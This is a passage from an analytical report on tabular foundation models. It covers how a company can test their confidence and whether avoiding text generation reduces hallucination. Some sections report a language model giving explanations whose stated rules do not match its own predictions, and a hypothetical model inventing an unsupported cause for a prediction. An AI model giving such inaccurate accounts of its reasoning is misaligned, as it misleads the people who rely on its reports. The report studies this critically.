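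A company doesn't know which of these shapes its table resembles, if any. It would also struggle to set a threshold, because the number of clusters depends heavily on the number of query rows. The average number of clusters ranged from about 480 to 740 with 300 query rows, but from 9,000 to over 23,000 with 5,000. Hu and Ghelichi suggest using their measures as a check before applying TabPFN to a new table, but they didn't test the measures on real tables or compare them with average confidence. Like CALD, the method doesn't identify the individual rows at fault.

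*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) uses TabPFN's outputs to compute a set of plausible probability distributions for each individual row. A credit manager might then see a range of 40% to 75% instead of a single figure of 60%. On TabArena's multiclass datasets, the sets were small and often contained the true distribution. However, the true distributions were partly simulated, so it is not yet known whether wide sets would flag wrong predictions on a company's own data.

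### A test sequence for a company

Since each of these signals misses some kinds of error, a company should combine several checks. It can run the first four on past data before it uses the model.

The first step is to split the past data to match the intended use. To predict next month's payments, the company should put older invoices in the context and use the newest ones as query rows, leaving a gap of about a month between them because labels take time to arrive. To predict payments by new customers, it should keep all of a customer's invoices on the same side of the split. In *Beyond IID*, random splits made one grouped dataset look trivially easy. *Beyond IID* describes the best way to validate models on such data as an open question, so trying several cut-off dates is sensible. A temporal split only tests the model on past changes, so it would miss the effects of the next recession.

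Next, compare predicted and actual numbers for each important category, and include the counts:

| Category | Invoices | Expected late | Actually late | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 4,000 | 200 | 212 | 173 to 227 |
| Foreign | 400 | 40 | 71 | 28 to 52 |
| New suppliers | 30 | 3 | 6 | 0 to 6 |

The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the actual number falls within the normal range about 95% of the time. The model clearly underestimates late payment on foreign invoices. The table is weak evidence about new suppliers, because even if their true late-payment rate were twice the predicted one, the actual number would fall outside the normal range only 39% of the time.

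This check can find errors that averages hide, such as the consistent underprediction of loan defaults that Baesens and colleagues found. It misses errors in small categories and in any combination of categories that nobody thought to list.

The company should then run a boosted-tree model on the same rows and have a person review those where its predictions differ strongly from the TFM's. *When to Trust a PFN* cites earlier findings that separately trained models often agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. A second TFM would be less useful, because TFMs mostly make their mistakes on the same rows. Trees may also be less overconfident than TFMs on very noisy data. De Melo Costa and colleagues found this in simulations, though their measure makes the size of the difference uncertain. No study seems to have measured how many TFM errors this comparison would catch.

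Agreement between a tree model and a PFN is weak evidence that they are right. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) tested whether models could recognise records that break the rules of a business system. Even with columns describing the links between tables, both trees and PFNs caught at most 2% of the records in which a value didn't match the formula that should have produced it. An example might be a tax amount calculated at the wrong rate. The two models would agree on nearly all of these records, and both would be wrong. The study concludes that catching these errors requires reading the rule's code, so a company should check such formulas directly.

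The fourth check tests whether confidence drops on categories that weren't in the context. The company takes, say, 50 known suppliers, removes all their invoices from the context, and has the model predict those invoices as if the suppliers were new. As a control, the model predicts them again with the suppliers' other invoices in the context. Neuralk-AI uses a similar design in ten artificial tests, each of which checks one known weakness of TFMs against a control table. If accuracy drops from 92% to 84% without the suppliers' history, average confidence should drop by about as much. If confidence stays at 92%, the company can't rely on it to flag new suppliers.

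The result depends partly on how the software encodes unknown values. Seldon, for example, replaces a missing category with the average of the category codes and flags the value as missing. If a company's software turned an unknown supplier into a missing value, Seldon would give that supplier a code from the middle of the list.

The same check works for outcomes. If the company removes every invoice with a certain reason for delay from the context, all the model's predictions for such invoices will be wrong. The share of these predictions above the confidence threshold is the share of these errors that withholding low-confidence predictions would miss. Planted categories don't represent every kind of new case, however. The 50 suppliers are established, and real newcomers may differ from them in other ways, such as being more likely to fail.

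Once the model is in use, the company has to store every prediction and compare it with the outcome. This is the only check in the sequence that can catch a change in how familiar customers behave, but it takes time and needs enough cases. If the model predicts that 5% of invoices will be late and 8% are, the gap is clear over 1,000 invoices (80 late instead of 50) but could be chance over 100 (8 instead of 5). Until the outcomes arrive, the company can track the model's average confidence on each batch.

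Comparing predictions with outcomes is misleading if the company's own actions change the outcomes. A customer who gets a reminder because of a high predicted risk may then pay on time, which makes a correct prediction look wrong. An applicant who is refused credit never gets the chance to repay or default, so the company can't find out whether the refusal was a mistake. The company can partly correct for this by handling a small random sample of cases without regard to the prediction and making the comparison on that sample.

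## Does giving up text generation reduce confabulation?

A TFM can't invent a source, a reason or a new label, because its output has no place for one. But it can still give a confident answer that its context rows don't support, which is also confabulation. Language model researchers usually call this hallucination, and their theory of its causes shows how much a company gains by switching to a model that produces no text.

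### What vendors claim

SAP comes closest to making the claim outright. In a sponsored article on Axios, SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, says SAP-RPT-1's specialist design "reduces format-related errors and hallucinations". Elsewhere, SAP (2026) contrasts language models, which predict the next word, with SAP-RPT-1, which predicts the next field in a table row. In announcing Prior Labs' TabPFN-3.5-Plus, SAP promises accurate predictions but doesn't mention hallucination.

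Other vendors mostly argue that language models are the wrong tool. Fundamental (2026), a San Francisco company that sells a TFM called NEXUS, says language models are poorly suited to tables. Kumo's *Foundation Models for Structured Data* attributes the poor fit to their architecture, and AWS's *Fundamental’s Large Tabular Model NEXUS is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* advertises "accurate, deterministic predictions". The strongest wording is in a news article, The Biggish's *Fundamental raises $255M for tabular AI model that sidesteps LLM limitations*, which says NEXUS reasons over billion-row datasets "without hallucinations".

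Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Language models confabulate because they generate open-ended text.
2. A TFM outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of labels or for numbers.
3. It therefore can't invent anything.
4. Its output can therefore be trusted.

No vendor states all four, and the vendors disagree about the last. Herzig wants users to validate their data and keep humans in the loop. According to VentureBeat, NEXUS is meant for split-second decisions without a human, such as blocking a card payment.

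### Why language models hallucinate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a well-calibrated language model will state some falsehoods even if its training data contain none. The proof concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training corpus give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in it. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus didn't contain that birthday. About 20% of the birthday statements in new text should therefore give birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much is still unseen.

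A model that only repeated birthdays from its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to a fifth of real birthday statements. A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it hasn't seen. Since it can't tell which of 365 dates is right, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. When the model writes text, about a fifth of its birthday statements are then false. In short,

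hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms are negligible if the corpus is large and the possible falsehoods far outnumber the facts. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes the result as showing that the hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts still unseen. The result doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or follow rules, as arithmetic does.

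Kalai and Vempala point out that the same model can either predict text or generate it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is useful. But if the model uses the same probabilities to write a sentence about what a named person had for lunch, the sentence will almost certainly be false. The falsehood comes from drawing one possibility at random and presenting it as fact, not from the probabilities themselves.

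### Does the theory depend on text?

The first step of the vendors' argument is therefore only partly right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and finds that it doesn't rely on next-word prediction or any particular type of network. The paper links generating answers to the yes-or-no problem of judging whether a possible answer is valid. A model that often can't tell valid answers from invalid ones must also produce invalid ones.

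One of their theorems covers multiple choice, which is close to what a TFM does in classification. If each question has C possible answers and exactly one is right, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × m

where m is the lowest error rate that any model of the given kind can achieve on the yes-or-no problem. With two possible answers, the factor in front of m is 1. If no such model can separate right answers from wrong ones with less than 30% error, at least 30% of the probability goes to wrong answers. Restricting the model to a list doesn't change that.

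Kalai and colleagues also explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday is right once in 365 tries, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Log-loss instead penalizes unfounded confidence. Giving every date a probability of 1/365 produces a loss of 5.9, while putting 90% on one date produces an average loss of 8.2.

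TFM developers generally train classifiers with log-loss, which is an advantage, but developers pretrain language models with the same loss. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and became less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding preferred answers. A TFM's protection therefore comes from reporting its probabilities and from having no later training that teaches it to guess.

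### Customers seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate also works for a company's table. Suppose the context contains 10,000 invoices, and 300 of them went to customers who appear only once. About 3% of the next invoices will go to customers who don't appear in the context. If the company is expanding, the share will be higher.

The TFM lacks information about these customers, just as a language model does about an unknown birthday, but the TFM can express its uncertainty as a probability. When a language model has to name a date, its answer doesn't show that the other 364 were equally likely. If 5% of comparable invoices come late, an ideal TFM gives the new customer's invoice a 5% chance of being late, so it doesn't have to invent an answer.

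The shortage is worse in tables in one respect. A model that has seen a birthday once could repeat it correctly, because birthdays never change, but one late payment is weak evidence of how a customer usually pays. Under the blending formula used earlier for suppliers, a customer whose only invoice was late gets an estimated late-payment rate of (1 + 20 × 0.05) / (1 + 20), or 9.5%. Estimates for customers with two or five invoices are almost as poorly supported.

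The theorem of Kalai and colleagues about facts seen once gives no useful bound for a target with only two labels. Its lower bound subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. That term is about 0.005 for birthdays, but it is 2 for "late or on time", which makes the bound negative. Targets with many possible values, such as ledger accounts or part numbers, are closer to the birthday case.

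### What a fixed set of answers rules out

| Failure | Language model | TFM |
|---|---|---|
| Names a reason for delay that the company doesn't use | possible | impossible |
| Cites a document that doesn't exist | possible | impossible |
| Returns an unreadable or incomplete answer | possible | very unlikely |
| Predicts an amount that never occurs | possible | possible in regression |
| Gives a confident answer without a basis | possible | possible |
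| Can answer "I don't know" | yes, though training discourages it | no |

The first rows matter to a company that feeds predictions into other software, because an invented account number could stop a payment run or send money to the wrong place. But the restriction that prevents a model from inventing a label also prevents it from producing a correct new one, as in the earlier sanctions check example.

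A decoder like TabPFN-3's has no "I don't know" output, partly because its weights on the context rows always add up to 1 and depend only on differences between similarity scores. If an invoice has a score of 10 with one past invoice and 5 with another, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. A less familiar invoice with scores of 1 and −4 produces the same weights. Earlier layers can learn to even out the scores for unfamiliar rows, but the formula doesn't require this.

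The weights can also be very concentrated. Biloš and colleagues found that in the layer of TabPFN v2 whose attention best matches its predictions, the largest weight on a context row averaged 0.925. A few past cases can therefore largely determine a prediction, and the output doesn't show how many did.

A company could add its own label for doubtful cases. If clerks marked some past invoices "unclear", the TFM would learn to predict that label for similar invoices. But the label would reflect what clerks found unclear, which may have little to do with where the TFM lacks data.

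### Tests with uninformative data

The most direct way to look for confabulation is to remove the information and see what the model does. *GOTabPFN* (2026), which adapts TabPFN to tables with very many columns, did this on Colon, a medical dataset with 62 samples, 40 of them in the larger class:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original values | 98.4% |
| Original values with strong added noise | 95.2% |
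| All values set to zero | 64.5% |
| All values set to the column average | 64.5% |
| Rows of values randomly exchanged between samples | 54.8% |

When given a blank row, the model appears to have picked the larger class every time, since its 64.5% accuracy matches that class's share of 40 out of 62. That is the best available guess. It would also be well calibrated if the model's stated confidence was about 0.65, but *GOTabPFN* reports only the accuracy.

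Exchanging the rows is more like a real accident, such as sorting one half of a spreadsheet and not the other. If the rows were unrelated to the samples and the model still predicted both classes in their true proportions, it would be right in (40/62)² + (22/62)² = 54.2% of cases, almost exactly the measured figure. Each exchanged row looks normal, so there is no reason for confidence to fall. Boosted trees would have the same problem.

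Other tests corrupt the labels. When Biloš and colleagues shuffled the labels in a regression test, TabICLv2's R² was close to zero, so the model found no pattern that carried over to new rows. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels in a two-class task, and TabPFN's AUC did not fall. Its attention also stayed on the two informative columns. Kumo instead added many columns of noise and reports almost no drop in performance for its model KumoRFM-2.

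These results show that TFMs are good at ignoring noise, but they show little about confidence. If a company's clerks record 35% of labels wrongly, a model should give a probability of only about 0.65 that the recorded label matches the true one, even when the true label is certain, but a model that gave 0.99 would have the same AUC.

A company can run the missing test in a few minutes by shuffling the "late" and "on time" labels in the context and then predicting its open invoices. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the columns and lateness, so if 5% of the labels are "late", every prediction should be near 5%, with some scatter from chance patterns. A predicted risk of 60% for an invoice would be a clear confabulation. The result probably depends on the synthetic prior, because a network trained on few tables without patterns will tend to predict as if a pattern existed.

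*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compared predicted risks with the true risk of every simulated patient. On one calibration measure, TFMs matched a form of logistic regression called FLIC in 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios. TabICLv2 did worse with its default configuration and was overconfident in four of eight main settings. Even 3,000 patients with known outcomes did not guarantee good calibration for any model, including the logistic regression. A TFM can therefore be overconfident even on clean data with no missing categories or later changes.

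### Language models and TFMs on the same tables

Instead of using a TFM, a company could also paste its table into a language model's prompt and ask for the missing labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way, without tools, and compared it with eight conventional classifiers. On 11 small datasets, it closed only about 42% of the performance gap between always guessing the most common class and using the best conventional classifier.

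The researchers then tested five possible reasons. Claude could find and copy a column containing the answer even among about 60 columns, so it could read the table. Rounding the numbers and asking for fewer predictions at once made no difference, and making the classes completely separable helped only a little. The number of columns mattered most. When they mixed the original columns into 1, 2, 4 or more new ones, Claude was the only method whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With 16 or more columns, it was usually no better than guessing the most common class.

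Garnelo works for Fundamental, which has an interest in language models failing. But the rounding result weakens an explanation from Fundamental's own chief executive, Jeremy Fraenkel, who told VentureBeat that language models fail on tables because they break numbers into pieces. The test doesn't fully refute his explanation, because even a rounded number may be broken into several pieces.

The researchers also checked whether Claude had memorised the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked about those rows. All the conventional models scored zero, since they can't predict a class they have never seen. Claude recovered the missing labels of two famous datasets, iris and breast cancer, almost perfectly. This is cheating in a benchmark, but the same ability could be useful in a company. A language model that has read about sanctions checks could suggest one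 as the reason for a delay before any invoice has that label, though it could just as easily suggest a reason that doesn't apply.

*TabICLv2* compared its TFM directly with Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of Qwen3.5 on nine classification datasets. The language models were competitive only when given eight labelled rows. With 16 or more, TabICLv2 was clearly more accurate and far cheaper to run. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, likewise finds that language models do best when labels are extremely scarce. It also cites evidence that four of eight widely used tabular benchmarks are contaminated, which could make language models look better than they are.

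Vendors report larger gaps with less detail. SAP promises up to 3.5 times the prediction quality of language models on its product page but doesn't define prediction quality. A footnote there refers to numbers "assumed" for a company with €1 billion in revenue. Kumo reports an AUC of 0.68 for language models on RelBench, a benchmark of linked tables.

All these comparisons test language models without tools. A language model that can run code can train boosted trees or call a TFM. Garnelo and Czarnecki warn that their results may not hold for later models.

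Neither they nor *TabICLv2* compared calibration, so it isn't clear whether TFMs' probabilities are more trustworthy than those of language models on the same tables. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, answering questions about a table's contents. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested how well confidence separates language models' right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored between 0.42 and 0.76 when the model judged its own answer, and between 0.78 and 0.86 when it was based on whether the answer changed after the input changed or the model answered again.

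### When a language model explains the prediction

Most users want a reason as well as a probability, and vendors are adding text back to provide it. SAP offers a natural-language interface called Chat-RPT. Kumo sells KumoRFM-2 as a tool for language-model agents. In the talk *Foundation Models for Structured Business Data*, Kumo's co-founder Jure Leskovec (2025) presents the language model as a "reasoning brain" that works with a predictive one. In an example from VentureBeat, a customer-service agent uses Kumo's model to estimate how likely a customer is to leave, then uses a language model to tailor the conversation and the offer.

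Suppose a TFM gives an invoice a 70% chance of being late, and a language model has to explain this to an account manager. The language model receives the probability and the invoice, which is large and went to a foreign customer. It might write that the customer has cash-flow problems, which sounds plausible but isn't supported by anything in the table. If the TFM's probabilities have been reliable, the account manager could easily trust this explanation too.

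Garnelo and Czarnecki's study found that such explanations can be poor even when a language model explains its own predictions. They asked Claude for its predictions on 20 simple two-column tasks and for the rule behind them. In 10 tasks the predictions largely matched the data, but in four of those the stated rule did not. In the other 10, neither the predictions nor the rule matched the data. A language model that explains a TFM's prediction has even less information about how the prediction was made, because another network computed it.

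Attribution reduces this problem. SAP says that its models show how much each factor affected a prediction, and Kumo's software has an option to explain a result. If the language model may only rephrase a list of factors and their effects, software can check its text against the list and reject anything extra. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when the source needed to check a statement is available. However, attribution only describes the model. It might show that the size of the invoice raised the predicted risk by 12 points, but not why this customer pays large invoices late.

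Language models can also affect the input. The one ConTextTab uses to encode text cells doesn't generate text, so it can't invent a cell's contents, although its associations come from text outside the company. The risk is greater if a company uses a language model to fill in a payment terms column from contracts. An invented "60 days" then looks like any other cell, and the TFM uses it as if it were correct.

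### When a TFM fills gaps

A TFM can also produce invented data without any language model. Suppose 1,000 past invoices lack their payment terms, and a perfectly calibrated TFM gives each a 70% chance of 30 days and a 30% chance of 60 days. The company can use these probabilities in three ways:

| What goes into the empty cells | Wrong cells | Share with 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier value | 300 | 0% instead of 30% |
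| A value drawn at random from the probabilities | about 420 | about 30% |
| The probabilities themselves | none | 30% |

Drawing values at random, as a language model does when it writes, has the effect that Kalai and Vempala describe. The column looks right as a whole, but 42% of its entries are false. Choosing the likelier value produces fewer false entries but distorts the column's overall distribution. Only storing the probability avoids false entries, but most business software has no field for it. The company should at least mark the filled cells.

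When a TFM generates entire rows, for example to create test data without real customers, it repeats the random draw for every column. SAP's contrast between predicting the next word and predicting the next field no longer matters here. If each predicted field becomes an input for the next, the TFM generates a row much as a language model generates a sentence.

Vendors promote gap-filling as a strength. Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) report in *Data Language Models* that their company's model, Schema-1, reconstructs missing values with lower average error than classical statistical methods and leading language models. That is a good reason to prefer Schema-1 for this task, but the values it reconstructs are still estimates.

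SAP plans to run SAP-RPT on the International Space Station by early 2027. According to *From Orbit to Enterprise* (Bown, 2026), the model will reconstruct missing sensor values from historical data, and the crew will receive written explanations and reports. This is a difficult use for any model, since past data will suggest a normal temperature even if the sensor failed because a part overheated.

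### Are a TFM's errors easier to catch?

The best argument for giving up text generation is that a company can count the model's errors. It can automatically compare 10,000 predicted probabilities with 10,000 recorded outcomes, whereas somebody has to check each statement in a generated report. Errors that a company can count are also easier to correct. The company can adjust predicted probabilities using its own data, but there is no comparable correction for invented reasons in a report. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, adjusting the probabilities on 500 local rows made every TFM equivalent to the logistic regression after the same adjustment. With only 100 rows, the adjustment usually made calibration worse.

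The strongest argument against the claim is that an error in a single prediction is harder to notice with a TFM than with a language model. A language model can flag missing information or request it, and a reader may notice an absurd reason. The study of table questions also found that a language model's wrong answers tend to change when the question is repeated. A TFM with fixed settings returns the same number every time. AWS advertises this as a benefit, and it does help with audits, but it means that repeating a prediction can't reveal an error. The company could instead compare the TFM's separate passes over shuffled copies of the table, although the TFM may make the same mistake in all of them.

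A bank that scores thousands of similar loans and records every default has much to gain from a model that doesn't generate text. The benefit is smaller for a buyer who has to decide about one supplier with no history. That buyer might learn more from language model output that prompts them to get the supplier's accounts than from a TFM's predicted probability of 5%.
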